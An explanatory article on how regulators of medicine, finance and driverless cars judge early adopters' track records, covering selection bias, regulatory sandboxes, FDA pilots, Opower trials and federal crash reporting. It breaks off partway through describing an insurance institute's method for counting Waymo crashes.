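# How early adopters' track records become evidence for regulators of novel technology

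## What a first adopter's track record can tell a regulator

An early adopter is a firm, hospital, city or other body that uses a new technology before the regulator has settled rules for it. Regulators of medicine, finance and transport often let a few early adopters go ahead, then rely on their track records when deciding what to allow next. A track record consists of the documented outcomes of real use and the amount of use that produced them. This amount, called the exposure, may be measured in miles driven, patients treated or days traded. A count of accidents means little without it, since three injuries in ten thousand miles is a far higher rate than three in a hundred million.

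A regulator would like evidence about real use before it permits a technology, but that evidence exists only after someone has permission to use it. *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, by the legal scholar Matthew Wansley (2016), gives examples from the United States, where regulators did not know whether e-cigarettes helped smokers quit or how autonomous vehicles would affect the collision rate. An American agency that wants to write a rule must answer public comments, weigh costs against benefits and be ready to defend its reasoning in court. It lacks the information that each step requires, so it waits. Meanwhile the industry grows and finds allies, and by the time the agency can justify a rule, it may no longer have the political strength to pass one.

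Wansley proposes letting agencies run experiments, randomised where possible, and impose a temporary moratorium on use outside them. This would require a new statute, which Wansley thought Congress was unlikely to pass. Wansley also concedes that such experiments may not suit catastrophic risks or harms that take decades to appear. Regulators more often have to rely on voluntary demonstrations, which are trials or early deployments that firms chose to enter.

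Testing before approval remains useful even when early use provides evidence. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared medical devices in the European Union and the United States and found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American requirements. In their economic model, the EU would gain from more testing before approval, and surveillance after approval could add to the benefit.

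### Routes to first use

Regulators permit first use in several ways, and the route affects what sort of record comes back.

- A regulatory sandbox is a programme that lets chosen firms test a product on real customers under relaxed or adapted rules and supervision. The UK's financial regulator runs a well-known one. Sandbox tests tend to be small and short, so the regulator sees a few cases closely.
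- A no-action letter is a regulator's statement that it does not intend to take enforcement action against a described activity. The rule itself stays in force. Unless the letter asks for reports, the regulator may learn little from what follows.
- An exemption lifts a particular requirement for a particular product or user. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for devices that treat rare conditions, where a maker could hardly find enough patients for a full trial.
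- A staged permit begins with a narrow operating domain, meaning the conditions in which a system may work, such as certain roads, patients or products. The regulator widens it when the holder passes a stage gate, a result that must come before wider permission.
- Approval with a follow-up study opens the market at once and obliges the maker to go on collecting data.

The last of these depends on a regulator's willingness to approve while doubts remain. High-risk devices in the United States need "reasonable", not absolute, assurance of safety and effectiveness, according to the *National Law Review*'s summary of FDA's guidance on uncertainty. FDA describes the guidance's approach as a way to give patients timely access to devices whose probable benefits outweigh their probable risks. The device industry's trade group pushed for several changes to the draft, with mixed success. MedTech Dive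 reported that FDA kept its plan to hold advisory committee meetings on data collected after approval.

A track record can also come from abroad. US law requires the FDA to publish the earlier marketing history of each high-risk device it approves. *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* used those disclosures to identify which devices approved from 2013 to 2023 had been authorised first in other countries, and which had already been withdrawn from a market.

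### From a record to a decision

Suppose a group of hospitals puts a new heart implant into 1,000 patients and reports 20 serious complications. A regulator who allows the implant everywhere on the strength of that report has made four inferences:

1. The recorded outcomes are true. Twenty patients had complications, and nobody relabelled a serious one as minor.
2. The outcomes are complete. No patient fell ill at another hospital without the news getting back, and no hospital dropped out of the group after a bad month.
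3. The technology did better than the alternative. That takes a benchmark, the performance of the existing practice, measured on comparable patients.
4. The result will hold for other users, versions and places: for surgeons with less practice, for next year's model, for sicker patients.

Each of the four inferences can fail even if the other three hold. An auditor may confirm every entry in a record that omits the worst cases, and a complete and honest record from one hospital may be a poor predictor of results at another. Anyone who builds or judges a record therefore has to separately record and compare outcomes, decide how much experience is enough, check for missing failures and manipulation, and only then ask how widely the result applies.

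The legal setting can limit what a track record shows about a technology under different rules. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, points out that FDA clearance gives device makers some protection from lawsuits, and that deregulation removes it, which may change how much they invest in safety. A device's record under one regime is therefore an uncertain guide to its makers' behaviour under the other. Rogers also had to link scattered data on rule changes, firms, prices and product safety, because no one had connected them to particular types of device.

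Selection bias is error that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from the cases the decision is about. Suppose a track record covers 1,000 implant patients, all treated at specialist centres, and 2% had complications, but the rate in ordinary hospitals would be 5%. If specialist centres treat a tenth of the country's patients, the national rate will be 4.7%, more than double the rate in the record, even though every figure in the record is correct.

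Survivorship bias is selection bias that arises because failures drop out of the record. For example, twenty firms might each try a new loan product on 1,000 customers. Eight stop offering it after a tenth of their customers default, and the other twelve continue with a default rate of 2%. A regulator who surveys only the firms still offering the product finds a default rate of 2%, but 1,040 of all 20,000 borrowers defaulted, or 5.2%.

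A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a result. Statisticians construct it so that, over many repetitions, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. If a fleet has 10 crashes in 1 million miles, the interval for its crash rate runs from about 4.8 to 18.4 per million miles. The fleet's observed rate is better than a benchmark of 15, but its true rate may be worse. With 100 crashes in 10 million miles, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 8.1 and 12.2, which excludes the benchmark.

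However, the interval does not account for bias. For 20 complications in 1,000 implants, it runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, well below the 4.7% complication rate that the country would experience. Adding more patients from the same specialist centres would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

### What makes regulators comfortable

A regulator has to stop gathering evidence at some point. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, built a mathematical model of that choice, with drug approval as the main application. The regulator watches trial results come in and decides when to approve, knowing that a dangerous product will damage its reputation and that an approval is hard to take back. Carpenter writes the harm observed by time t as

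X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the true danger of the product, z(t) is random noise with mean zero and variance t, and σ sets the size of the noise. Dividing by t gives an estimate of μ with a typical error of σ/√t. Four times the observation halves the error, so each extra month of review teaches the regulator less than the month before. The regulator approves once the payoff from approval exceeds the expected damage to its reputation plus the value of waiting for more information. A product whose benefits already seem to outweigh its dangers may still have to wait.

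The model predicts that firms that submit many products get quicker decisions, even if their reputation for safety is below average, because the regulator is less unsure about them. If so, a regulator's ease with a firm is not a reliable sign that the firm is safe. The model also predicts quicker approval for the first drugs for a disease, because organised patients press hardest when they have no treatment. Carpenter's larger point was that established firms can enjoy these advantages without having "captured" the regulator, or bent it to their own interests.

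Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, tested the second prediction on 1,080 new drugs that firms submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and that the FDA later approved. Later entrants waited longer. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order was associated with 3.6 more months of expected review. Disease characteristics had a strong influence on this pattern and firm characteristics did not, which fits patient pressure better than industry influence as an explanation.

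The economist Ariel Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014) found the reverse for medical devices. Stern studied high-risk devices such as pacemakers and heart valves, whose makers generally have to apply for premarket approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, this is one of two main paths to the American market and requires clinical studies. The other path relies on similarity to a device already on sale. Stern took every approved application submitted from 1977 to 2007 and ordered the devices by submission date within FDA's product codes, which are narrow categories such as drug-coated stents. Stern controlled for the year, the medical specialty, the firm, its experience with FDA and whether the device qualified for faster review. Stern ran the same analysis on drugs from the same period, grouping them by disease instead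 of product code.

| Stern's comparison | Drugs | High-risk devices |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals studied | 693 | 847 |
| Categories | 187 | 249 |
| Average review, all products | 23.5 months | 18.1 months |
| Average review, first in category | 19.3 months | 21.5 months |
| Change in review time per later place in the queue | about +2% | about −1% |

For devices, the link between entry order and review time comes almost entirely from the first entrant, and it disappeared when Stern left the pioneers out. Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the first rival to apply after the pioneer's approval. The journal version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2016), gives the same figures.

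Unfamiliar technology does not fully explain the delay. Stern tested whether reviewers were slower because they needed time to understand an unfamiliar machine, using heart devices, where FDA sometimes opens a new product code for a variation on something it knows well. FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in 1984. From 1997 it gave some later defibrillators their own codes, one group because the design put two electrodes in the heart instead of one. If unfamiliar technology caused the delay, the first device in such a code should have passed quickly. But across eight families of heart device, being first in a product code was still associated with a delay of 5.3 to 7.2 months, after Stern controlled for whether the device was the first of its whole family.

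Stern detected no additional delay for the first device in a family, but there were only eight such devices, one per family. The estimated times were one to two months shorter for these devices, with standard errors of nearly six months, so the 95% interval runs from about a year shorter to nine or ten months longer. Novelty could still have a sizeable effect, but the data do show that something other than novelty slows down the first device in a category.

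Stern's candidate explanation is uncertainty about what an application should contain. Drug makers know they will usually need three phases of trials, and FDA sets out its requirements in detail. Device trials vary with the device, and a firm may learn what FDA wants only after applying. Stern gives the example of Acorn Cardiovascular, which believed in 2002 that it was close to approval for a device to shrink enlarged hearts. FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

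To test the idea, Stern looked at four documents, published between 2008 and 2010, in which FDA set out how it would judge certain stents, heart valves and catheters. These were established products, and FDA had received applications for five drug-coated stents before it published criteria for them. After the documents came out, average review times fell by 2.8 to 6.6 months, depending on the product. When Stern matched each device with two similar ones from categories without such a document, the most cautious estimate was a fall of 6.1 months, or 41%.

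This part of the study is more suggestive than firm, because it covers 64 applications, only 15 of them from after publication, and FDA chose which products to write guidance for. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 because only the fast approvals among more recent submissions would have been visible by then. The guidance comparison needs submissions from 2008 and later, so some of that survivorship bias may have returned and made the fall look larger than it was.

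Still, the results point to two kinds of learning that are easy to confuse. One is about how a defibrillator acts on the heart and how it fails, and the other is about which trials, measurements and bench tests a reviewer should accept as sufficient. A pioneer pays for both, but its rivals benefit from much of the second because the pioneer's application also helps FDA learn how to evaluate later ones. This happens even though an approval legally benefits only its holder. FDA's *Device Pre-market Approval Overview* calls an approval "in effect, a private license" for one particular device.

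The contrast with drugs is consistent with this. Where the format is already settled, a first entrant faces less procedural uncertainty, and the regulator's wish to get a first treatment to patients can have more influence. Direct contact with reviewers may also help. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports a study of FDA's breakthrough therapy programme, which since 2012 has given some drug developers guidance from senior regulators throughout development. The study found that the programme can shorten the time to market while maintaining safety standards. But FDA admits only drugs with early signs of a substantial improvement over existing treatment, so the findings may not apply to ordinary drugs.

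None of this shows that regulators grow comfortable because early use went well. Stern measured the time from application to approval, and a rival could apply soon after the pioneer's approval, before patients had used the pioneer's device for long. The shorter review may owe more to a written precedent than to any record of outcomes. A quick review is also not necessarily a sound one, and Stern expressly leaves aside the balance between speed and safety. A firm or hospital that hopes its experience will count would do well to agree with the regulator early on what to measure and how, because even many favourable results may do little if the regulator has no settled way to judge them.

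Going first is expensive. Stern estimates that a 7.2-month delay costs a pioneer about 8% of a device's lifetime revenue and equals 16% to 21% of the time the pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. In Europe, a slow assessment also uses up patent life because the patent term runs from filing, and *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) notes that device makers there have no legal way to recover that time.

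Costs like these influence who volunteers. Among makers of heart devices, small private firms without a wealthy parent accounted for 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on which of Stern's three definitions is used. The samples are small, and the difference is only marginally significant on two of the definitions. If the difference is real, the first record a regulator sees will tend to come from firms with money to spare, while followers' products will more often come from firms without it.

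## Choosing who goes first

Volunteers differ from firms that hold back in more than money. A firm that knows its product works has little to fear from an outside evaluation, and a well-run firm can take part in one more easily. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) gives both as reasons why early results may be better than later ones. Among 1,903 microfinance lenders, Allcott found that the roughly 2% that had joined academics in randomised trials were older and larger than the rest and spent less per borrower.

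Bias can also make an early adopter's record understate a technology's benefits. An organisation that likes to try new things may already have several effective programmes with the same aim, which leaves less for the next one to improve. A hospital with excellent infection control would gain little from a new sterilising device, so its record would show less benefit than the device could bring elsewhere.

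Regulators then select among the volunteers. Insisting that firms be ready to test favours organised firms, and looking for a good safety record favours safe ones. Both tend to make the early record better than the record from general use would be. But a regulator that reserves places for firms in need of its help will turn away some experienced firms with large legal departments. The net effect is hard to predict from the entry rules, so anyone judging a record needs to know how many firms dropped out at each step and what they were like.

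### The UK sandbox, step by step

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its regulatory sandbox to applications in June 2016. Applicants had to offer a genuinely innovative product that would benefit consumers, show that they needed a sandbox test and be ready to run one. Accepted firms entered in cohorts for a six-month test. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) records 146 applicants to the first two cohorts. The FCA accepted 50, and 41 of them had tested or were testing by the time of the report.

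The other nine could not run their tests, some because they could not reach an agreement with a partner they needed. Banks also refused accounts to some sandbox firms, particularly those that used distributed ledgers (shared databases like those behind cryptocurrencies) or hoped to become payment institutions. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the requirements to become an insurer and had to work through an established one. Banks and insurers therefore influenced which tests took place, and the early record contains little about new firms that carry insurance risk themselves.

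A widely cited figure from the report is that around 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first cohort were continuing towards a wider market launch. Ellis reported in *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox* that 69 firms applied to that cohort and the FCA accepted 24, of which 18 would test shortly and six would wait for the second cohort. According to the FCA, 75% of the firms it accepted completed their tests, which is also 18 firms. The 90% figure therefore represents about 16 firms.

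| Firms in the denominator | Number | Share known to be heading for launch |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a test | 18 | 89% |
| Accepted by the FCA | 24 | 67% |
| Applied | 69 | 23% |

The lower percentages are also uncertain. The 67% figure counts the six postponed firms as if they had given up. If all six later headed for launch, the share would be 92%. The range for applicants is much wider, from 23% to 97%, because the FCA gave no figures for what became of the 45 firms it turned down, some of which may have launched without a sandbox test. A regulator could narrow that range with little effort by contacting rejected applicants a year later.

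"Continuing towards" a launch is also a weak measure of success because it describes a plan. Around a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort had significantly changed their business model by then, so some would launch a different product from the one they had tested. Even a successful launch does not show whether customers benefited.

Other organisations have since made the figure seem to cover more firms than it does. Financial Reporter's headline, *90% of FCA's Sandbox firms heading towards launch*, leaves out that the figure covers only firms that completed a test. The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* (2024) keeps the original wording but prints it beside a total of 195 approved companies, so a reader could easily think a result for about 16 firms describes the whole programme.

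The FCA's acceptance rate also changed over time. Its *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) shows that it accepted 35% of applicants to the first cohort and 40% to the second, but 14 of 142, or 10%, in the year to March 2026, though some of those applications may still have been pending. (It counts 55 acceptances in the first two cohorts, against 50 in the 2017 report. Firms that moved from one cohort to the next may explain some of the difference.) Either the FCA became choosier or more unsuitable firms applied, and either way a record that pools all the years mixes firms that went through quite different selection.

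An outsider can do little to correct for this. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox accepted firms* names each firm and describes its product, but gives no test results. In most of the sandbox's tests of automated financial advice, qualified advisers also checked the algorithm's output as a safeguard, so a clean record would reflect both the algorithm's performance and the advisers' checks.

### Funding as a measure of success

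A sandbox firm may prosper because the sandbox helped it or because the FCA picked a good firm. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, tried to separate the two explanations with data on the money that UK financial technology firms raised between 2014 and mid-2019. Their main comparison covers 56 firms, mostly start-ups, from the first five cohorts. In each quarter they compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. All 56 eventually passed the FCA's selection, so acceptance alone cannot explain a difference between them. In simplified form, their equation is

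y(f,t) = β·post(f,t) + θ(f) + τ(t) + ε(f,t)

where y is the logarithm of one plus the money that firm f raised in quarter t, and post changes from 0 to 1 when the firm enters. The term θ absorbs whatever is constant about a firm, τ absorbs whatever affects all firms in a quarter, and ε is the remaining noise. That leaves β as the estimated effect of entry. The estimate is sound only if early and late entrants would otherwise have followed the same trend, and their funding showed no sign of diverging before entry.

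Entering the sandbox raised the amount of funding by about 15%, or $700,000 at the average deal. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. A second comparison, with 158 similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same results. Because most firms raise nothing in most quarters, the 15% depends partly on the choice to add one to the amounts before taking logarithms. The change in the chance of funding is easier to interpret. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports that entry improved firms' survival and increased their patenting.

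But investors care about returns, and a product can make money for them while its customers lose, as an expensive loan may do. The increase in funding was strongest in the first two quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, which is about as long as a test lasts, so much of the money arrived before anyone had the full results. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that investors took acceptance as a certificate of quality. The gains were larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about. A regulator that treated the funding as evidence of a firm's safety would be relying on investors who had relied on its own decision to admit the firm. A firm's survival is also weak evidence, since extra money keeps it going whether or not its customers do well. The researchers wrote that it was too early to evaluate effects on consumers.

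A second study casts doubt on even the benefit to firms. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, matched each sandbox start-up with one outside company of the same age and industry. Sandbox companies did better than their matches, but no better after the sandbox than before it. This suggests that the sandbox attracts or picks stronger companies but does little to improve their performance. However, the funding comparison had only 38 pairs, so it could easily have missed a 15% rise in funding.

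The two studies differ on the cause, but both imply to a regulator that firms entering the market by the ordinary route may not do as well as sandbox firms. On Hellmann and colleagues' account, sandbox firms were stronger from the start, while on Cornelli and colleagues' account, they gained money that later firms won't get without the FCA's stamp.

### Nine companies and a general rule

In 2017 the FDA began a pilot of "precertification" for medical software, under which it would appraise how a company worked and then ask it for less evidence about each product. The FDA chose nine of the 103 applicants, including Apple, Verily, Johnson & Johnson, Roche, Samsung and the start-up Pear Therapeutics (Brennan, 2017, *Apple, Verily and J&J Among 9 Selected for FDA Digital Health Pilot*). It considered company size, clinical area, the risk of the product and a "demonstrated record of quality and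 organizational excellence".

That last criterion weakened the test. The FDA wanted to learn whether an appraisal could identify companies that make safe software, so it needed to include some that don't. The sample was also very small. Even if the FDA had drawn nine companies at random and all had done well, the result would have been compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 28% among companies in general.

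The limit of nine came from a law on government paperwork, not from statistics. A federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes other legal obstacles. The FDA could formally apply the new approach only to devices on its De Novo route, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device. Few devices qualified, so the FDA could not test the approach widely. Any special requirements it set for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot.

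The FDA set no fixed criteria for the early appraisals because it did not want to constrain the design too soon, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. Participants volunteered much extra information, but the FDA struggled to put it into a consistent form. The agency concluded that the approach was impractical under existing law.

The FDA found that a company appraisal could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and this finding may still apply beyond the pilot's nine companies. If an appraisal is not enough for companies chosen partly for their excellence, it is unlikely to be enough for weaker ones. A success among the same nine would have been much weaker evidence about other companies. Al-Faruque (2022) points out in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* that established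 companies have more data to support an appraisal than newcomers do. A rule based on company appraisals could therefore also favor the kinds of companies selected for the pilot.

### Bias that survives 111 trials

A larger sample would have helped the FDA, but sample size does not correct selection bias. Allcott's study shows this most clearly because every site in it ran a randomised trial. The company Opower sent households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. By February 2013 it had run 111 trials with 58 American utilities, covering 8.6 million households. Households in each trial were randomly assigned to get the letters or not, so the estimate for that site was sound, but the utilities that took part were not chosen at random. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten.

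Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average electricity saving at the next 101. The letters had cut use by about 1.7% at the early sites. Two standard methods of adjusting for differences between households predicted savings of 1.92% and 1.67% at the later sites, but the actual saving was 1.26%. In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

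The method with the larger error had adjusted in the wrong direction. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others, and they made up 36% of households at the later sites, compared with 12% at the early ones. Heating alone would have made savings higher at the later sites, but something else about those sites reduced savings by more than the heating added.

Allcott identified several mechanisms:

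- Utilities often began with heavy users of electricity, who had more to cut. When a utility extended the programme to another group of customers, the saving fell by 0.09 percentage points on average, and much of that fall disappeared once Allcott controlled for usage.
- Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more strongly.
- Utilities owned by investors mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked and until states had tightened their conservation rules. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they paid less attention to what the utility sent them.
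- Large utilities were more likely to join, but their customers seem to have saved less, possibly because city dwellers are less likely to know their neighbours. This pushed the bias the other way.

Only the first of these looks like deliberate targeting. According to Opower's co-founder, neither the company nor the utilities knew much at first about where the letters would work best. A regulator therefore cannot rule out selection bias by showing that nobody tried to choose the most favourable sites. Even in hindsight, Allcott found that utilities' measured characteristics accounted for just under a third of the fall in savings from earlier to later utilities.

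Allcott also sets out the condition under which a sample can stand in for everyone else. Let Y(1) be a household's electricity use if it gets the letters and Y(0) its use if it does not, so that Y(1) − Y(0) is the effect of the letters. Let D be 1 for a household in the sample and 0 for one in the population that the decision is about, and let X be everything the researchers have measured about the household. The condition, called external unconfoundedness, is

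D ⊥ (Y(1) − Y(0)) | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The condition holds if, among households with the same measured characteristics, being in the sample is unrelated to how strongly a household responds. For a heart implant, Y(1) would be a patient's outcome with the implant and Y(0) the outcome with existing treatment. The condition would fail if patients at specialist centres gained more from the implant than patients elsewhere with the same measured characteristics.

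With many sites, a weaker condition is enough:

E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 1] = E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 0]

Here τₛ(x) is the average effect at site s on people with characteristics x, E is the average across sites, and Dₛ is 1 for sites in the sample. Effects may differ between sites as long as their average is the same inside and outside the sample. The two averages will tend to match if someone picks a large number of sites at random, but they may not if sites decide for themselves whether to join.

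### When skill matters: carotid surgery

Opower's letters were much the same everywhere, but the results of surgery depend on who performs it, so selection can mislead more. Allcott describes carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a hardened artery in the neck. Two large trials in the 1990s admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. The trials found it relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. In 1998 Wennberg and colleagues, using broader hospital data, reported significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. For some types of patient and hospital, drugs might have been the better choice.

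Selection can therefore reverse a decision as well as exaggerate a benefit. Suppose an operation prevents five strokes per 100 patients and, at the hospitals in a trial, causes two, for a net reduction of three. At a hospital where it causes six, the operation results in one additional stroke per 100 patients, even though the trial's result was correct for the hospitals that took part.

Such differences seem to be common. Of 4,653 American hospitals in Allcott's data, 1,265 had hosted a trial of a surgical or radiation procedure. These hospitals were larger than the others, performed more operations and had lower death rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. They also had more complications, perhaps because they treated different patients. Whether a regulator finds trial hospitals "better" may therefore depend on the measure used.

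### Ways to correct the selection

Reweighting is the easiest remedy. If a tenth of the patients in a record are over 80 but a third of future patients will be, an analyst can count the older patients more heavily. This requires data on the people who will use the technology later, and it corrects only for measured characteristics. It also requires overlap, meaning that the sample must contain some cases of each relevant kind. Of Opower's 101 later sites, 61 belonged to utilities whose characteristics fell outside the range of the first ten. When Allcott adjusted for utilities' characteristics, the predictions were unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites.

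Recruiting ordinary sites can also correct for differences that nobody has measured, but it takes money and persistence. In the 1980s, evaluators of a large American job-training programme hoped to choose training centres at random within groups defined by size, region and quality. They approached 200 centres, and 16 eventually agreed to take part. A regulator can do better by making participation a condition of early use. But less experienced users will then treat some of the patients, and the regulator may have to pay for record-keeping that a leading hospital would already have.

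Choosing at random from all the sites that would use the technology deals with the problem most directly. In Allcott's simulations, randomly chosen Opower sites predicted the overall average better than the same number of sites taken in the order they joined. The gap closed only when the last 10 to 30 of the 111 sites were added. Random choice costs more than taking volunteers because some of the chosen sites will be distant, reluctant or badly equipped. The sample also loses its advantage if many of them refuse.

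Some regulators can test a rule without relying on volunteers. The Penn Program on Regulation lists two rigorous policy pilots by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. In one, the SEC suspended price restrictions on short sales, which are bets that a share will fall, for some stocks and kept them for others. In the other, it had exchanges use wider price steps for some smaller companies' shares. The SEC did not let companies choose their group, so keenness and skill could not determine who got the new rule.

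Compulsory random assignment suits rules that a regulator can apply to some cases and not others. It would be much harder to order a randomly chosen hospital to adopt an unfamiliar implant. Compulsion also imposes costs on firms that never agreed to the experiment, and traders may change their behaviour because they know a pilot is temporary.

A wider sample is not worth having if the regulator has to give up a sound comparison to get it. Allcott also estimated Opower's savings without the randomised control groups, by comparing each site's electricity use before and after the letters began. These estimates were less accurate than predictions from randomised trials at other sites, even though those predictions had selection bias.

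There are still good reasons to begin with the most capable adopters. Allcott notes that this gets the most benefit for the money when capacity is limited or nobody yet knows whether a programme works. With a dangerous technology, starting with them should also mean fewer people are harmed while its faults are unknown, and skilled users are more likely to notice and report those faults. If the technology fails even for them, the regulator can stop early with some confidence.

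If a technology succeeds with its first adopters, the regulator knows that it can work under favourable conditions, but needs to test it with a second group before assuming that it will work elsewhere. The regulator should choose that group before the first results arrive, ideally at random from the hospitals or firms that would use the technology under general permission. It should also keep a list of everyone who applied, was refused or withdrew, with enough detail to compare them with those who stayed.

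## Recording outcomes and comparing them with the old way

A track record depends on which outcomes count, who records them, how exposure is measured and which benchmark is used. A regulator and an early adopter should settle these choices before use begins, because once results arrive each side can favour the definitions that suit it. With a driverless car, a crash could mean any contact or only contact that sets off an airbag, and the company, the police or an insurer could record it. Exposure could include or leave out miles driven with nobody in the car. The benchmark could be all drivers in the region or only sober drivers in recent cars.

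Researchers at an insurers' institute and at the American robotaxi company Waymo started from the same federal crash reports but got results of different sizes because they made these choices differently.

### What the federal crash reports contain

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required certain companies to report crashes since 2021. Its Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their operating domain, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but require a human driver to watch the road throughout. Companies must report a crash only if the system was in use at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

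The current version took effect in June 2025, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out its two deadlines:

- Within five days, a company must report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, it must also report crashes after which a vehicle needs towing.
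- By the middle of the following month, it must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems that damage property, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the vehicle struck something or the crash involved no other vehicle.

The duty begins when the company hears of an alleged crash from any source, whether or not it has confirmed the facts.

From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes with automated driving systems and 787 with Level 2 systems, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Nobody can tell from these counts which technology is safer, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Millions of cars have Level 2 systems, so 787 may be a low number, but it may also leave out many crashes. NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on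 Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash in a privately owned car unless the owner gets in touch. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a way to compare technologies, and said it can ask for mileage when it investigates. The reports do seem useful for finding defects. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's contacts with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. One strange crash may reveal a fault, but regulators need a crash rate to make a decision about wider use. Even the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, has complained that the data are of limited use for analysis without vehicle counts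 or miles.

A change to the reporting threshold could also have reduced the number of reports in the summer of 2025 without any car driving better. Before June 2025 companies had to report even trivial contacts, but since then they have been able to leave out many low-speed bumps to a stationary car. Consumer Reports, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, objected that the new version of the program drops some reports and does little about companies that under-report.

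### California's move away from disengagements

For years the best-known statistic about self-driving cars was the number of disengagements, which California required companies to report each year if they tested with a human at the wheel. A disengagement occurs when the system hands control back to the human, or when the human takes over because safety seems to require it.

Disengagements were a poor measure of safety. A takeover is not itself a harm, and the count depends on what a company tells its test drivers. If one company's drivers take over at the first sign of trouble while another's wait until a crash is close, the cautious company reports more disengagements even though it runs less risk. A company could also improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban streets. In California's reports for 2019, Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, with 18,050 miles per disengagement against 13,219.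 But Baidu had six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, less than a tenth of Waymo's distance, so the 95% interval for its figure ran from roughly 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement.

A company can simulate what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, but the result depends on its simulator. There are also no interventions to count once the company removes the driver, which is when a regulator most needs a record.

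California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, which the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) described as the most significant update since the DMV first permitted driverless testing in 2018. The DMV now requires data on miles travelled and fuller collision reports, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* also lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the data to be reported. Inside Global Tech notes that robotaxi companies must still meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules do not change.

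Reports of immobilised vehicles cover a harm that crash counts miss. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars froze and jammed major junctions (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Hard braking is common enough to give an early signal, but like a disengagement it can be hard to interpret, because a car may brake hard after misjudging a gap or because a child ran into the road.

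### How the Insurance Institute counted crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published an outside comparison in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took NHTSA's reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and cut them down in four steps:

1. They started with 1,692 records and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. One crash could produce several records because companies filed updates, and because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both had to report every Cruise crash.
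2. They excluded 239 incidents that took place off public roads, happened while a human was driving or were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. Two more reports lacked a usable description. That left 736 crashes.
3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about such a crash in a car without costly sensors or a famous name on its side. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. Counting the maybes, 22% were police-reportable.
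4. They kept the 64 police-reportable crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver. They could not calculate rates for other companies, including Cruise with its 41 driverless crashes, because only Waymo published adequate mileage.

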